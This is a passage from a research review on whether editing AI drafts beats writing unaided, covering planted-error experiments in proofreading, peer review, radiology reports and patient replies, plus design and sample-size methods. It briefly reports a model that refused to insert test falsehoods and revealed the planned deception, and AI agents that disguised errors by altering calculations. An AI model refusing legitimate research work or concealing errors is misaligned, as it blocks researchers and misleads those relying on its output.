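Students checking an unfamiliar essay had an advantage over students checking their own, and someone editing an AI draft is also checking text they didn't write. This counts in favour of AI drafts, because people who write unaided also have to proofread, and their own text may be what they are worst at checking.

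The effect of rereading a faulty draft several times is harder to predict. The students who gained from familiarity had first read a correct version, so they knew how each sentence ought to go. Someone who rereads an AI draft becomes familiar with its errors too, and those errors may start to look as if they belong. One experiment came closer to this situation. People read, copied, memorised or paraphrased sentences, half of which contained errors, before they proofread. Earlier exposure didn't change how long the proofreading took. People were slower and less accurate with common words and with words that were easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

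An editor who already knows what the draft should say has a better chance of finding its errors. A doctor who examined the patient that morning may notice a wrong dose because she remembers roughly what the right one is. A colleague who is covering the inbox and learns about the patient from the draft has no such memory to check it against. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments on familiarity mostly used misspellings and wrong words, which a reader can spot without knowing whether the text is true.

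### Planted errors in peer review

Specialists might find more errors than students, especially in their own field. Peer review offers a way to test this, because journals routinely ask experts to look for faults in manuscripts.

In 1998 Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a paper describing a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, with ten major and thirteen minor errors planted in it. About 200 replied. On average, reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper found 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions found 30%, and those who wanted to accept it found 17%. Two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

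In the same year, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in the methods, analysis and interpretation of a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted but not yet published. The 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on two of the eight on average, and 16% found none. The researchers also varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but neither affected how many weaknesses reviewers found.

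In the largest of these experiments, published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of randomised trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that they invited 607 reviewers, and *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or 29% to 33%.

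These figures are low for experts, but they probably understate what the reviewers noticed. Editors ask reviewers to judge a paper, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the migraine experiment the reviewers who wanted to accept the paper had no such reason to stop, yet they reported the fewest errors. The task was also harder than most editing. A biased method of assigning patients to treatments is harder to recognise than a wrong drug name, and reviewers can't look up the correct answer in a reference work.

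Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a workshop or a self-taught course and found that training only slightly increased the number of errors they detected. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four trials with 616 reviewers, in which journals tried training, mentoring or feedback from editors. On average, these had no effect on the quality of the reviews, but results varied between trials and the estimate is imprecise, so some kinds of training could still be useful. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the missed errors, because in the one trial that recorded it, reviewers spent nearly two hours on each manuscript with or without training.

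### Radiologists checking reports

Checking a short medical report is closer to what a doctor does with an AI draft. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues asked twelve radiologists at different career stages to check 100 Chinese emergency reports. Half the reports contained a total of 64 planted errors, including omissions, misspellings, wrong words, wrong units and confusions of left and right.

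Six of the radiologists worked under conditions meant to match those of a language model given only instructions, and the other six under conditions that matched those of a model also given six example reports. Each group had two residents (doctors still training in the specialty), two attending radiologists (who have finished that training), and two senior radiologists. The table gives both catch rates for each pair.

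| | Instructions only | With six example reports |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 35.9%, 40.6% | 51.6%, 53.1% |
| Attending radiologists | 65.6%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 70.3% |
| Senior radiologists | 71.9%, 73.4% | 84.4%, 93.8% |

The more experienced radiologists caught far more of the planted errors. If these catch rates held for the discharge letter, where the break-even rate is 70%, all four senior radiologists would do better by editing, the attending radiologists would do about equally well either way, and the residents would do worse by editing. This assumes that every doctor introduces 0.3 errors when editing and makes 1.5 when writing alone, which is unlikely because the less experienced doctors would presumably make more.

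Examples may also help readers find errors. The two residents who had only instructions caught 28% and 39% of the left–right confusions, while the two who also had examples caught 78% and 83%. But with only two different residents in each group, those given examples may simply have been better proofreaders. The radiologists raised false alarms on 2% to 8% of the reports, so the high scorers were not flagging everything.

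Many of the planted errors contradicted something else in the same report. A report might place a bone fragment in the left little finger under "Findings" and in the right one under "Impression", or give a liver lesion's size as 1.2 centimetres in one place and 1.2 millimetres in another. A careful reader can catch these errors without seeing the scan. If an AI draft names the wrong hand both times, a reader can't detect the error from the text alone.

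Shen and colleagues also collected 50 reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals, mixed them with 50 sound ones and gave them to three more radiologists. A resident caught 62% of the errors and an attending radiologist caught 72%. Those rates are only slightly higher than the best rates for planted errors among doctors of the same rank, which is some evidence that planted errors are not wildly unrealistic.

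Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to test a language model, DeepSeek-R1, as a proofreader. It caught 61% of the planted errors with instructions alone and 84% after receiving the six examples. Over 90% of its alarms in that test were correct. But when they ran it on 800 reports from everyday practice, only 117 of the 207 reports it flagged (57%) had real errors. Half the reports in the test contained errors, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of a proofreader's alarms will be false even if its skill stays the same.

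### AI reviewers and missing information

Litvak gave AI systems the harder task of finding the 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Litvak first listed 62 types of error, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. The systems found nearly all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting text. For example, Litvak removed the sentence from one paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

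The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models, so the scores are probably out of date. They also can't be compared with the 29% to 33% that human reviewers found in medical trials, because the papers and the errors were different.

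Different systems tended to miss different errors. All the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. An editor who wants a second machine check would therefore do better to run a different model than to rerun the same one.

The extra catches take more time to read through. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. Some of the other comments may point to real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check which were correct. The count of 71 is also uncertain, because another AI model decided whether a comment matched a planted error and Litvak checked only a sample of its decisions.

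All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and the assurance that the researchers had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and published the one that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing statements.

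The radiology results suggest that omissions are not always so hard to find. DeepSeek-R1 found only three of the twelve omissions with instructions alone, but all twelve when it was also given the examples. The twelve radiologists caught about 60% of the omissions and only a slightly higher share of the misspellings. In those reports, an omission often meant that the "Impression" left out something that was still described under "Findings". When Litvak deleted the preregistration statements from the psychology paper, nothing left in the paper showed that they were missing. A visit note that omits a penicillin allergy usually gives no sign of the omission either, because the allergy is recorded in the patient's chart and the editor has to think of looking there.

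## How to design an experiment with planted errors

To test whether people in the proofreading experiments would have done better writing the text themselves, an experimenter has to plant errors in a draft, have some people edit it and others write without it, and count the errors in both groups' texts. A poor choice at any step can make editing look safer or riskier than it is.

### Comparison groups

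Once an experiment has an unassisted condition as its baseline, the researchers decide whether the same people should work both with and without a draft.

In a crossover design, each participant works both with and without AI help, so differences in skill largely cancel out. *Astra* (2026) describes such a test of software that drafts reports on CT scans. Each radiologist wrote reports on half of a set of 40 scans with the software's help and on the other half without it, then swapped the halves two weeks later.

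The weakness of having each participant work in both conditions is carry-over, where one condition affects performance in the other. A radiologist who has read the AI's report on a scan may remember it when writing about the same scan unaided. Acosta and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant different scans in the two conditions. But someone who has just found a wrong dose in one draft may read the next more suspiciously, or double-check their own writing. Using separate groups prevents both problems but requires many more participants.

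### Where the draft comes from

The draft should come from the AI system being studied. If experimenters instead plant errors in a person's text, they may miss whatever makes mistakes in AI prose easy or hard to notice.

Asking an AI system to write the errors itself can fail. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial test of how well people work with AI. When they told the model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the planned deception. They now let the model write its draft normally, then use a program to insert the errors.

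Researchers also have to remove the draft's natural errors before planting new ones. Otherwise, they will count an editor's correction of a natural error as a false alarm.

### How ReXErr makes realistic errors

*ReXErr*, by Rao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a method for inserting errors into chest X-ray reports to create training data for error-correcting software. Experimenters could use the same steps to prepare drafts for people to edit.

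One study drew up twelve categories of error from mistakes that radiologists had marked in AI-generated reports and from what three radiologists said about the errors people make. The categories include invented findings, denials of real findings, wrong locations, wrong measurements and misspellings.

Some errors only make sense in certain reports. For example, a report must mention a breathing tube before an error about the tube's position can be added. A program therefore searches each report for keywords about devices, measurements, locations and severity. It then picks three errors, normally one that adds content, one that depends on the keywords and one that affects the language. The program favours rare keywords, but only 6% of the main set of reports contained wrong measurements, compared with 38% for wrong locations. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrites the report with the chosen errors,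 and another model matches the new sentences to the originals and labels the changes.

A clinician reviewed 100 of the altered reports and judged 83 plausible. The other 17 contained errors that neither a person nor an AI system would make, such as a breathing tube in place of a pacemaker in a sentence about wires in the heart. In an experiment, such errors would raise the catch rate and might reveal that somebody had planted them.

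The method can also leave clues that reveal the errors. In one report, GPT-4o changed a tube's distance from the fork of the windpipe from 4.3 centimetres to 4.3 millimetres, but left the correct figure in the summary. A reader could catch that error without seeing the X-ray. *CorBenchX* (2025), which presents a rival set of faulty reports, criticises ReXErr for such contradictions and for putting exactly three errors in every report. People who noticed this could stop checking after finding the third. An experimenter with a few dozen drafts can avoid these problems by having a specialist check each one and by varying the number of errors.

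### Type, severity, number and position

Readers catch some types of error far more often than others, so the average catch rate depends largely on the mix of types planted. An experiment that plants mostly misspellings will make editing look safe. Peh and colleagues instead plant unsupported statements and omissions, which earlier studies had found to be common in machine-written summaries.

Larger errors are easier to find. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and detected 29% of planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error in scientific papers. A subtle citation error slightly misquoted a result, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion.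 Experimenters should rate how harmful an error is separately from how hard it is to find, because an error that is hard to see can still be dangerous, like an extra zero in a dose.

Too many errors in one draft will put readers on guard. Zubeldia and colleagues made twelve errors for most papers, put four in each of three copies, and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms. The positions of the errors also need to vary. If all the omissions come near the end, when readers are tired, researchers can't separate the effect of omission from that of fatigue. A good solution is to prepare several versions of each draft, so that a given sentence is wrong for some participants and correct for others.

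An error that everyone or no one finds cannot show a difference between groups, so experimenters test the errors on a few people first. *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* describes a pilot of a twelve-error test for students, with eight to ten people per group. The researchers aimed for catch rates between 20% and 80%, and planned to rewrite any type of error that was caught more than 90% or less than 10% of the time.

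Removing planted errors that pilot readers find very easy or very hard to catch makes a test better at comparing readers but worse at estimating how many errors survive in practice, because the experimenters have partly chosen the catch rate. Experimenters comparing editing with writing should use the pilot to remove ambiguous or absurd errors, but keep realistic ones even if they are very easy or very hard to find.

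### What participants know and can look up

Telling people that a draft contains errors makes them search harder than they would at work, but leaving out the warning doesn't solve this, because participants often notice errors themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples with the help of a biased AI system, and 93% of those warned about errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. A sensible compromise is to give everyone the warning a workplace would give, without stating an error rate, and to ask at the end what they suspected. Results from each participant's first document are especially informative because the participant hasn't yet learned what to expect.

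Editors should have the same source material that unassisted writers need, such as the patient's chart or the case file. Without it, they can only judge whether a statement sounds right, and the experiment will be biased against editing. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which people looked for defects in video games. When the AI misjudged a defect, participants were right 20.3% of the time with AI help alone and 27.4% when they also had reference material. Those working without AI were right 32.2% of the time, so the reference material offset only part of the loss in accuracy.

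Participants especially need sources to find omissions. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, a lawyer can check a false citation against the record but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. This is true of many legal memos but too strong for texts that contain clues to what is missing, as the radiology reports did. The sources shouldn't make errors too easy to find, though. A one-page summary of only the facts that the draft gets wrong would make editing look safer than it is.

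### Incentives

Peh and colleagues point out that paying people for each error they catch encourages them to flag correct statements too, because there is no penalty for doing so. Paying for speed favours people who submit the draft unread. With no reward, participants may skim a letter that a doctor would read carefully before signing. The fairest scheme pays participants more when the final document has fewer and less serious errors, whether those errors came from the draft or the writer, and it applies the same terms to people writing without AI.

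### Auditing every final document

An auditor must check the unassisted documents as thoroughly as the edited ones. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found incorrect sentences in 12.3% of AI-generated reports and 11.0% of radiologists' reports. If they had checked only the AI-generated reports, they might have blamed AI for errors that were almost as common in the radiologists' reports.

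An auditor also cannot treat a human-written document as the answer key. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI and people extracted data from hospital records. In nearly half the cases where they disagreed, the AI was right.

The list of planted errors can bias the audit. An auditor who has the list will find every planted error that remains in an edited document, but no such list exists for the mistakes of unassisted writers, so the edited documents would look worse than they are. The auditor should therefore search all the documents without the list. Somebody else can use it later to work out which errors came from the draft.

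The auditor should not know who had a draft, but this is hard to hide. In *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, Talwalkar, Chartash and colleagues (2026) had instructors write feedback from scratch or edit an AI summary. Raters who were not told which texts were AI-assisted still identified all the unassisted ones and 93.5% of the assisted ones. They may have judged by length, since the typical unassisted text had about 45 words and the typical edited one about 312.

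Differences in length between edited and unassisted documents complicate error counts. Suppose an edited note makes 30 statements, two of them false, and an unassisted note makes five, one of them false. The edited note contains more errors, but a smaller share of its statements are false. The shorter note may also leave out things the reader needs. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance what each document must contain, and count missing items as errors.

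### Scoring what the editor did

If participants mark errors, the scoring key should require them to say what is wrong. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a student who marked a fabricated citation because of its punctuation would get no credit.

When participants edit a document instead, the key has to distinguish between the ways they can handle each planted error. *PaperAnchor* (2026), a study of AI agents that revise scientific papers, records whether the agent corrected each error, deleted it, left it or disguised it. An agent disguised an error by changing a calculation until it produced the wrong number. A person could do the same by altering the rows of a table to match an incorrect total. Deleting a false statement may create an omission if the document needed the correct version.

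Signal-detection theory separates an editor's skill from a general willingness to make changes. It assumes that each statement arouses some degree of suspicion, with false statements arousing more on average, and that the editor changes any statement above a certain threshold. Let H be the editor's catch rate and F the share of correct statements that the editor changes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas

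d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)].

Schotter and colleagues calculated sensitivity, d′, for proofreaders, where Φ⁻¹ converts proportions into standard deviations. An editor with a d′ of zero can't tell false statements from true ones. Response bias, c, is positive for an editor who is reluctant to make changes and negative for one who makes them readily.

Here are two invented editors who each check 20 planted errors and 100 correct statements.

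| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors changed | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Correct statements changed | 5 (5%) | 30 (30%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.49 | 1.37 |
| Response bias, c | 0.40 | −0.16 |

Editors A and B have the same catch rate, but Editor A is much better at telling true statements from false ones. If Editor B became cautious enough to change only 5% of the correct statements, the theory predicts that B would catch just 39% of the errors.

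The best threshold for changing a statement depends on how common errors are. Peh and colleagues give a formula for it. Suppose that changing a true statement is as bad as missing a false one. If one statement in ten is false, an editor should change a statement only when the evidence is nine times as likely for a false statement as for a true one. If half are false, the evidence only has to be more likely for a false statement than for a true one. Drafts with many errors therefore encourage editors to be more suspicious than they need to be in ordinary work.

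An editor who catches all twelve errors in a test has an infinite d′ unless researchers adjust the counts. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, and to treat the false alarms the same way. The formulas also assume that suspicion varies as much for true statements as for false ones, which may not be the case. Omissions need a separate count because there is no text to mark.

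### How many people and documents

For two groups of independent documents, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²(σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference in average errors per document that the experiment should detect, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the error counts. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. In the radiology experiment by Acosta and colleagues, the standard deviations were 0.52 with AI drafts and 0.78 with templates. To detect a difference of 0.2 errors per report, or one extra error in every five reports, an experiment like theirs would need 173 independent reports in each group. With 30 in each group, about the number they had, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly half an error per report or more.

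Error counts in documents by the same person are correlated, because a careless writer is careless in most of them. If each person produces m documents, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many documents as it would if they were independent, where ρ is this correlation. The table shows how many people each group needs for two assumed values of ρ.

| Documents per person | People per group, ρ = 0.1 | People per group, ρ = 0.3 |
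|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | 173 |
| 5 | 49 | 76 |
| 10 | 33 | 64 |
| 30 | 23 | 56 |

Each additional document per person reduces the required number of people by less. If the within-person correlation ρ is 0.3, the study needs at least 52 people per group, however many documents each person receives. Ignoring this correlation makes a study look more precise than it is. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review, notes that the 8,580 evaluations in one X-ray study were repeated ratings, not independent cases.

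A crossover needs far fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. If everyone writes k documents in each condition and there is no carry-over, it needs roughly n(1 − ρ)/k people in total. With ρ at 0.3 and five documents in each condition, that is about 25 people. A design with two separate groups needs 128 people in total when each person writes ten documents.

These figures are rough because error counts are often mostly zeros and don't follow a normal curve. A simulation with realistic counts would give a better estimate. It should also allow for differences between cases, because a result from ten letters may depend on those particular letters.

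### Are planted errors too artificial?

Litvak divides the main objection to planted errors into two parts. The planted errors may not resemble real ones, and even if each is realistic, their relative frequencies may be wrong. In that case, reviewers might catch most planted errors but miss the kind most common in practice.

The usual alternative to planting errors is to let an AI system make its own mistakes and have experts count them, but experts miss some too. Suppose a draft has ten errors, the expert notices six, and the editor corrects five of those six and none of the rest. The measured catch rate is 83%, but the true rate is 50%, because the four errors that both the expert and the editor missed were never counted.

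Planted errors can help to measure this gap. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers on AI, of which human reviewers confirmed 263. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. If natural mistakes are equally easy to find, the 60 papers contain about 438 mistakes. Litvak suggests a similar correction for each type of error. If reviewers catch only a tenth of the planted errors of one type, each error of that type they find in a real paper would count as ten. This doesn't work for types that nobody catches. It also assumes that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, and the objection is to that assumption.

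The objection that planted errors are artificial is strongest against estimates of how many errors survive in everyday work. It matters less when two groups edit the same faulty drafts under different conditions, because both face the same errors. Comparisons between editors and unassisted writers fall in between, because planting twice as many errors could reverse the result. The best protection is to audit a large sample of the AI system's real drafts, then plant the kinds of errors found there at about the same rate.

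### A minimal four-group design

An experiment on hospital discharge letters could randomly assign doctors to four groups. All the doctors would get the same patient charts, the same pay and the same general warning about mistakes.

| Group | What the doctor starts from |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | The chart alone |
| Original draft | The chart and the AI's draft, natural errors included |
| Corrected draft | The same, after experts have removed every error they can find |
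| Planted errors | The corrected draft, with known errors added |

With ten letters per doctor, a correlation of 0.1 and error counts that vary as much as those in the radiology reports, this would take 33 doctors per group, or 132 in all. The main comparison, between the original-draft and unassisted groups, shows whether using this AI system leads to more or fewer errors than writing alone.

The other two groups help to explain the result. In the formula D(1 − s) + a > w, researchers can measure w, the number of errors people make when writing alone, in the unassisted group. They can measure a, the number of errors that editors introduce, in the corrected-draft group, because almost any error in its letters must have come from the doctor. They can measure s, the share of errors that editors remove, in the planted-error group, and estimate D, the number of errors in a draft, from the experts'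 audit of the original drafts. If these figures correctly predict the errors left by the original-draft group, researchers can use the formula to estimate how good a different AI system's drafts would have to be. If the original-draft group leaves many more errors than predicted, either the experts missed natural errors or doctors find them harder to catch than planted ones.

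## Clinical experiments with faulty drafts

Among clinical experiments, the chest CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues comes closest to comparing writing from scratch with editing a faulty AI draft, because it had planted errors, a group without AI drafts and an audit of every final report. Radiologists who edited AI drafts left 0.27 clinically significant errors per report, and those who started from a standard template left 0.38. With 59 reports, that difference could easily be due to chance. In an experiment on replies to patients, doctors failed to correct about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, but there was no group that wrote without a draft.

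### Planted errors in chest CT reports

In the CT pilot, one board-certified radiologist and two residents reported on the same 20 scans, each using AI drafts for half and templates for the rest. The averages work out to eight errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and eleven in the 29 that began as templates. If the reports are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with AI drafts to 0.23 more.

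The AI drafts also cut the median time from opening a case to signing the report by 138 seconds, from 573 to 435, or 24%. The saving varied between readers, and one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds, though that reader's median fell slightly. The time saved might not be worth it at the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, where the drafts would add 0.23 clinically significant errors per report, or one for about every ten minutes saved.

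The drafts were probably better than a real AI system's would have been, because GPT-4 worked from each scan's original report rather than the scan itself. It inserted the report's findings into the normal template, then added errors to half the drafts, such as a false finding or a missing one. Apart from these errors, the drafts gave readers another radiologist's conclusions. The template group did not have these conclusions, but it was also correcting a text, so 0.38 is not an error rate for writing from a blank page.

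The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. If the draft invented a lung mass, the highlight would draw the reader's attention to it. If the draft left out a real mass, the reader would see only an unhighlighted line such as "No consolidation or mass" and would have to find the mass on the scan. Highlighting may therefore have made errors of commission easier to catch than in plain text, without helping with omissions.

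About 15 of the 30 assisted reports started from drafts with planted errors, and these drafts contained between 15 and 45 such errors in total. Only eight clinically significant errors remained, and Acosta and colleagues did not say how many came from the drafts. The readers may have been good at removing planted errors, but some may also have survived without the auditor considering them significant. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and intended all of them to be clinically significant, but the radiologists who marked the reports judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant.

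The researchers compared the template reports separately with reports from clean drafts and with reports from faulty drafts, and found no significant difference in either case. With about 15 reports in each subgroup, they could have detected only a very large effect. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that radiologists can work safely from faulty drafts, and it can't rule out moderate harm. Four of its seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company co-founded by one of them, Pranav Rajpurkar.

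### Later radiology experiments

*First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment by several of the same researchers, using a working AI system whose errors occurred naturally. Seven radiologists each reported on 50 scans, switching every five scans between editing an AI draft and working without one. For each acute condition, the researchers compared a radiologist's report with the consensus of the other six.

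When the consensus was that a condition was present, radiologists with AI drafts reported it 86% of the time, and those without drafts 63%. When the consensus was that it was absent, they agreed 98% of the time with drafts and 97% without. On these figures, the drafts prevented many omissions and added few false findings. With drafts, the radiologists also felt more confident and found the work less demanding.

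The weakness is that the study scored each radiologist against the consensus of the other six, about half of whom would have had the same AI draft for any given scan. If the draft wrongly reported an inflamed appendix and most of them left it in, the consensus would be wrong too, and a radiologist who repeated the error would score as correct. Shared drafts can therefore raise agreement without raising accuracy. The jump from 63% to 86% is probably too large for this effect to explain fully, but an audit by radiologists who had never seen the drafts would have been much more convincing. Every scan also contained at least one acute finding, which gave the AI more chances to prevent a serious omission than it would have in ordinary work.

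In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists reported on the same 50 chest X-rays twice. Without AI, they typed into an empty box with no template. With AI, they first reviewed a list of suggested findings, then typed their reports while the software proposed the next few words, which they could accept with a single key.

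In this experiment, AI did not measurably improve the accuracy of the reports. An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured how well the main findings matched those in the original hospital report. It was 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because the score counts the original report as correct, a radiologist who spotted something the original radiologist had missed would lose marks. Average writing time fell from 114 to 105 seconds with AI, which could also be due to chance. The radiologist who accepted the fewest suggestions (41%) took slightly longer with AI than without.

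Studies that measure only speed can't show whether editing an AI draft is better than writing from scratch. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists who could copy and edit AI reports said that they took 13 minutes per CT scan instead of 26, but the researchers left accuracy and safety for separate evaluation. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026 and rated none at low risk of bias. No two had measured the same outcome in a comparable way, so their results could not be combined. In one of the studies it describes, AI assistance cut the reading time for brain scans from 61 to 53 seconds, but having AI draft the report's conclusions increased editing time.

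### Replies to patients with known errors

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises, doctors caught far fewer errors in AI drafts than the CT pilot might suggest. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each dealt with 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Every message came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

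Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment. Only five of the 20 doctors dealt with this last error.

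Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors, according to a synopsis by epocrates, a medical reference service. Their catch rate of about a third is close to the 39% that Shafto's volunteers achieved for errors of meaning. But those volunteers corrected 76% of misspellings, while at most seven of the doctors corrected the medicine's misspelt name. The doctors may not have been reading for spelling, or they may have noticed the mistake and assumed that the patient would understand.

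Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. Another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would miss many of these failures.

In a survey afterwards, 19 of the 20 doctors called the drafts helpful, 18 considered them trustworthy and 16 said they reduced mental workload. Fifteen thought the drafts were safe to use and 14 thought they were accurate, though all but one doctor had just sent at least one reply containing an error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 error-free drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. This fits the theory that people check less when they expect fewer errors. However, the experiment did not test that theory, because every doctor saw the same mix of drafts.

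The experiment had no unassisted group, so it also can't show whether the doctors would have done better by writing the replies themselves. A doctor who doesn't know the current vaccination guidance can't correct the draft, but would also give outdated advice without it. A hurried doctor might read the message about the sick child and think of a stomach virus without seeing a draft. The draft may have misled some of the doctors who missed that error, while others might have made the same mistake anyway.

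The break-even point is roughly one error in every seven replies, since retaining two-thirds of four errors leaves about 2.7 in 18 replies. If editing introduced no new errors, the drafts did net harm unless the same doctors would have made comparable errors at least that often when writing alone. That seems a high rate of serious errors for a practising doctor, so these drafts probably made the replies worse. But the result depends on how many drafts were faulty. If only one draft in 100 had been faulty and the doctors had caught the same share, one reply in 150 would have gone out with an error, and unaided doctors might well do worse.

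*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment with 13 retina specialists that did include unaided replies. For 21 common patient questions about retinal conditions, it compared replies by specialists, by AI systems, and by specialists working with GPT-4. The specialists with GPT-4 scored highest for overall quality and reported spending less time on each reply than when they wrote without it. This result is compatible with the low catch rate in the Baltimore–Washington experiment. The replies were given graded scores and the drafts had natural errors, so the average score can be high because most drafts are good, even if the editor would miss a dangerous one.

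### How closely edited replies follow the draft

Doctors who start from a draft may change their advice, even if they make no identifiable mistake. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, tested this in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used GPT-4 to invent 100 cancer patients with questions about their symptoms, and an oncologist checked that the cases were realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them fit to send.

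The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained. The content of the edited replies was close to that of the drafts and very different from that of the replies the oncologists wrote alone. The drafts contained more education, more advice on managing symptoms at home and more instructions on what to do if things got worse than the oncologists' own replies. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to say what the doctor would do next.

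Different oncologists also gave more similar answers when they edited. Chen and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.10 for replies written from scratch to 0.52 for edited ones. The drafts may have reminded everyone of the same useful points, or everyone may have adopted the AI's judgement. Chen and colleagues consider the second possibility a warning sign, because doctors would then be using the AI's assessment of the patient instead of using its wording to express their own.

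In 11 of 156 assessments, the oncologists judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child in the experiment by Biro and colleagues had the same fault, so those errors were of a realistic type, though they did not necessarily occur at a realistic rate.

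But an edited response can resemble the draft without being wrong. Chen and colleagues compared kinds of content, so their results can't show how many dangerous drafts stayed dangerous after editing. A doctor who would have written 34 words also becomes responsible for about 126 more when editing a draft, including statements the doctor would never have thought to make.

In a later South Korean study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors wrote notes on 50 past cases, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. On a scale of overlapping wording from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against the same doctor's earlier note. Five of the six doctors stayed closer to the AI's wording than to their own, even though they had recently formed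 their own account of each patient. The sixth stayed about equally close to both.

### Discharge notes, summaries and referral letters

The edited Korean notes stayed close to the draft, and three senior emergency doctors scored them higher for correctness and completeness than those written from scratch. The doctors were not told how each note had been produced.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kyoto whose results also favoured editing, though the AI drafts were worse than what doctors wrote alone.

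| Document and score | Written alone | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto discharge summaries, overall quality (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto referral letters, overall quality (0–10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Korean emergency notes, correctness (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Korean emergency notes, completeness (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |

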